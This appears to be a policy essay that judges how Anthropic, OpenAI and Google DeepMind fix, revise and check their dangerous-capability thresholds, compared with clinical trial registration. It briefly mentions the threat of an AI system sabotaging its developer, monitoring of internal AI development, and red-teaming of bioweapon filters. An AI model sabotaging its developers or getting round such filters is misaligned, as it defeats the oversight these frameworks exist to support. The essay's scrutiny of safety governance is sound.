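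OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) also defines its top level for hacking, "Critical", in words rather than by a fixed score, which leaves the room for argument already seen with AISI's simulated network. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from test results and expert assessments. A threshold without a fixed score can still prompt a warning if the company treats doubt as a reason to act, but the same wording would have let a less cautious company reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

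Standards for elicitation are no more firmly fixed. Google says it tries to apply "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power. Anthropic's policy once set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, but since October 2024 the company has asked only that testers match the effort expected of a realistic attacker. The newer standard is arguably better, because 1% might be far too little for some tests, but it is also much harder to check.

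All three companies therefore publicly specify the broad ability but leave most other details open. This is like registering a trial outcome as "depression at follow-up", which permitted 54 analyses in the earlier example.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to a registered plan. It specified some tests in advance, set a three-month interval between rounds of testing, and required a safety margin so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

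Anthropic's two main reasons were that fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that the best tests changed so often that having the board approve each one was impractical. Both reasons are plausible, but trial investigators also face changing circumstances and handle them through dated amendments. Anthropic could have kept a public list of its tests and recorded each replacement without asking the board to approve every one.

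When it released the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted to four shortfalls under the old one. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin.

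Anthropic's three-day delay in testing hardly matters. The weak elicitation is more worrying, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities. Few drug sponsors have volunteered a list of their own missed commitments like this. In the same update, Anthropic also relaxed several of the requirements it had not met, lengthening the testing interval to six months and removing the specific safety margin. The company said frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, which may well be true.

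### Eight days before release

The most disputed revision changed the safeguards rather than the tests. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 includes security against people who try to steal the model. On 14 May 2025 the company amended ASL-3 to no longer require protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning certain employees with privileged access. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

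Critics said Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, but if the term covered everyone with access to systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it might include much of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own insiders may not withstand outsiders either. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard, since it otherwise had little reason to change it that week.

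Anthropic had explained the change in the accompanying changelog entry. It argued that theft was not the main danger at this level, because amateurs who wanted help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick the public model into answering than to obtain a stolen copy. It added that the other risk, an AI system sabotaging its developer from inside, did not generally depend on theft. The company also presented the new safeguards as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 Protections* notes that Anthropic's policy let it release a model under a higher standard "than we are sure is needed".

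The critics accepted the argument about amateurs only in part, because a stolen model could spread widely and thieves might want it for other reasons. Some people defended the timing, arguing that a company often understands a risk better as the moment approaches and, under a voluntary policy, may honestly conclude that a lower bar is enough. The critics answered that companies publish these policies early so that outsiders can object before it is too late, and that eight days barely gives them time to do so.

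Judged by the standard for trials, Anthropic declared the change and explained it, but did not explain its timing. It is unclear whether the company had finished testing Claude Opus 4 when it made the change, or whether it had met the old security standard. A dated record of both would have shown whether the critics' main suspicion was right.

Six weeks earlier, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic had more quietly dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. The current policy's changelog lists this change, but the web log's entry for the same date mentions only the new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. Defenders replied that the policy already named the next thresholds and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus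 4 against them. That answers a complaint about missing thresholds, but the dropped promise was about defining the tests.

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework drew similar complaints. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises the new version for no longer tracking persuasion, which OpenAI had come to see as a matter for society. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure clearer but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

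### A threshold rewritten three times

Anthropic made the largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it remains free to pause at other times.

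Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023. The difference by 2026 was that the models were closer to the threshold. Earlier that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had written that models in the near future would probably cross its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The current policy has no threshold at that level, but it keeps a separate one for the danger that an AI system will sabotage its developer, which was the main risk the old threshold addressed.

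The company then revised the definition of its research threshold twice more. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate of progress, not in researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

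Each clarification made the threshold harder to meet, which looks suspicious. But if Anthropic was rewriting the definition to avoid an awkward announcement, it gained little, because it later said it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has not met it. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's overall course.

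But the announcement now commits the company to less than it would have under the old policy. The threshold triggers a list of Anthropic's own plans, including security research, monitoring of its internal AI development, and risk reports with outside review. The stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states, are listed as recommendations for the industry.

### When the tests ran out

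Claude Opus 4.6 *saturated* most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, meaning it scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

In one test, the model has to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic had set the cut-off at a 300-fold improvement, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold. The model therefore passed the cut-off only with the experimental scaffold. Anthropic reported the higher figure, as a cautious evaluator should, but did not rely on the automated tests for its decision.

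To judge whether the model met the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether, with three months of better tools and scaffolding, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. According to the company, they had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

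The company set no cut-off for the survey in advance. It expected a model at the threshold to get "many" positive answers, which could mean four or twelve. It also followed up only with the people who gave the five answers suggesting danger. This was reasonable where those answers conflicted with the same person's other answers, but some of the eleven reassuring answers might also have changed under questioning.

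METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the staff survey with access to its questions. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI helped them.

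METR found that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The phrase "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draw on when it released the model. The decision to release it was probably right, but the evidence Anthropic published didn't establish that at the time.

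The problem recurred two months later with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of its system card, the model saturated all the automated research tests, and one of 18 surveyed staff thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than ever. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people had spent on it, and suggested leaving such surveys out if Anthropic did not find them informative.

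*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* criticizes Anthropic for choosing to "basically proceed on the basis of vibes". It argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, you should either assume that it has the ability or admit that you needed better tests. Admitting the need for better tests seems right, but assuming the ability goes too far, since short tasks with clear answers can't show whether a model could manage a vague project for weeks. Still, Anthropic chose those tasks as a warning sign, and could have decided beforehand what it would do when a model passed them.

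When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the research threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6. A promise like this avoids the argument over the threshold, because reporting no longer depends on the company's judgement of a close case involving its own model.

#### Moving the line in a biology trial

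The system card for Opus 4.6 also reports a change that resembles outcome switching in medicine. In one trial, people with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, with the model's help. Experts' scoring rules listed 18 possible critical failures, so fewer failures in the instructions indicated a more dangerous model. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

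The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures. But Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to the summary of its card, low enough to trigger the warning under the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic declared the change and gave a reason two months before it published the Mythos Preview result, so this looks much better than most outcome switches in medical journals. Outsiders can't know whether the company had already tested early versions of the stronger model before declaring the change. The new threshold might be right, and since both numbers are public, other experts can at least argue about it.

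The time participants were given in the trial also changed, from two days with Claude Opus 4 to four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. They averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 failures respectively, so the group with the most time did best. Part of the apparent difference between models may be due to these differences in time.

Anthropic says it "pre-registered" its criterion for another biology trial, which had 20 participants. The criterion required people with the model to do significantly better than people with only the internet, and at least some to succeed fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the written results include no significance test for that comparison. They do include one between the new model and the previous one, which was not the registered question. The criterion was probably not met anyway, since the experts did not think any single plan was likely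 to succeed. The card gives no link to the registration, so readers can't check the criterion's wording.

The table applies the standard for changed trial outcomes to Anthropic's main revisions. The other companies publish too little about their thresholds for a similar comparison.

| Change | Declared, with reasons? | Made before the result was known? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: prespecified tests dropped | Yes | Yes for later models, though after trouble following the old rules |
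| May 2025: some insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Yes, but no reason for the timing | Unclear; eight days before release |
| February 2026: virus-trial warning lowered from 4.5 failures to 1.8 | Yes | Unclear for Opus 4.6, where it made no difference; announced before the Mythos Preview result |
| February 2026: promise to pause narrowed | Yes | Yes, but when Anthropic expected to cross a threshold soon |
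| July 2026: research threshold clarified | Yes | Four months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |

Anthropic does well in the table's middle column, far better than the trial authors in most audits, but poorly in the last column. It looks worse than its rivals partly because it discloses more. If Google changed an alert threshold, there might be no disclosure to record in the table.

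### What outside checkers can see

METR's review is the most thorough outside check described here, but it still depended on Anthropic. METR saw private material, including the survey questions, but only summaries of what the five employees said in the follow-up. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, and neither they nor their organisations may have a financial stake in the company. The policy requires such a review only when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

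Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review can establish that a risk report came out on time and went to the right people, but it will not assess whether the report's conclusions were correct, and a company with loose procedures could still pass such a review.

Some trackers record changes to the frameworks themselves, much as a trial registry keeps the version history of an entry. The entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an outside archive, dates the 2024 document and marks it as defunct. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and supplies marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, but in May 2026 its list had no comparison for version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define tests ahead of time, or for version 3.0, the complete rewrite. Google DeepMind published its latest version without a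 press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement. Because trackers compare the wording of frameworks, they can't detect changes to tests that the frameworks never described.

Checklists for model reports can also miss selective reporting. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. Readers can compare a system card with it to find missing descriptions of the scoring or the elicitation. But a developer that ran a test five ways and reported only one in full could still do well on the checklist.

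Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a page about safeguards, is the closest thing to a registry entry. It lists the company's past goals with their original wording, the date each was set, the deadline and the outcome. One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to build an internal system for finding ways round the filters on chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. The company recorded success in October, three months early, after a comparison with outsiders' attempts on its biological filters. Because the page keeps the original wording, readers can ask whether that comparison also covers the chemical half of the goal. Anthropic could record its tests for dangerous capabilities in the same format with little extra work.

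### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. The main rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table gives their terms as adopted, along with those of a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House.

| | Must developers fix tests beforehand? | Must they publish changes? | Must they report every test run? | Who can penalise a breach? |
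|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but they must define levels of risk | They must report changes to the regulator; the public may get only a summary | No | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No, but they must describe their thresholds | Yes, within 30 days, with reasons, if the change is material | No, only summaries | The state's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
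| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much as in California | No | The state's attorney general, up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far | Nobody; the commitments are voluntary |

The European code is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine them for breaking the Act. The regulator sees more than the public does because signatories must send it a report on each model before release. If it also asked for dated plans, it could compare them with the results.

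California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The journals' rules on trials have no equivalent enforcement, so nobody could make journals act when they ignored COMPare's letters.

This also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company that ignores its published cut-off of 45% has clearly broken its framework, but one that promised only to watch for "severe" harm can nearly always argue that it kept its word. A vague registry entry protects trial sponsors in the same way, but AI developers' lawyers have more reason to prefer vague wording because a million dollars is at stake.

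Companies can also keep their legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in other compliance frameworks. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for changing the framework. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond current legal requirements. Having two documents is not improper, but the better-known promises may not be the ones a court could enforce. Readers need to know which document takes precedence, as they do when a trial has both a registry entry and a protocol.

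The White House accord is the newest of the four. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who arrive after the tests will face the same difficulty as METR, because they can judge only the evidence the company kept and chose to show them. If the standards required developers to give the auditor a dated plan before testing and a log of every run afterwards, the auditor could compare the two without publishing anything dangerous.
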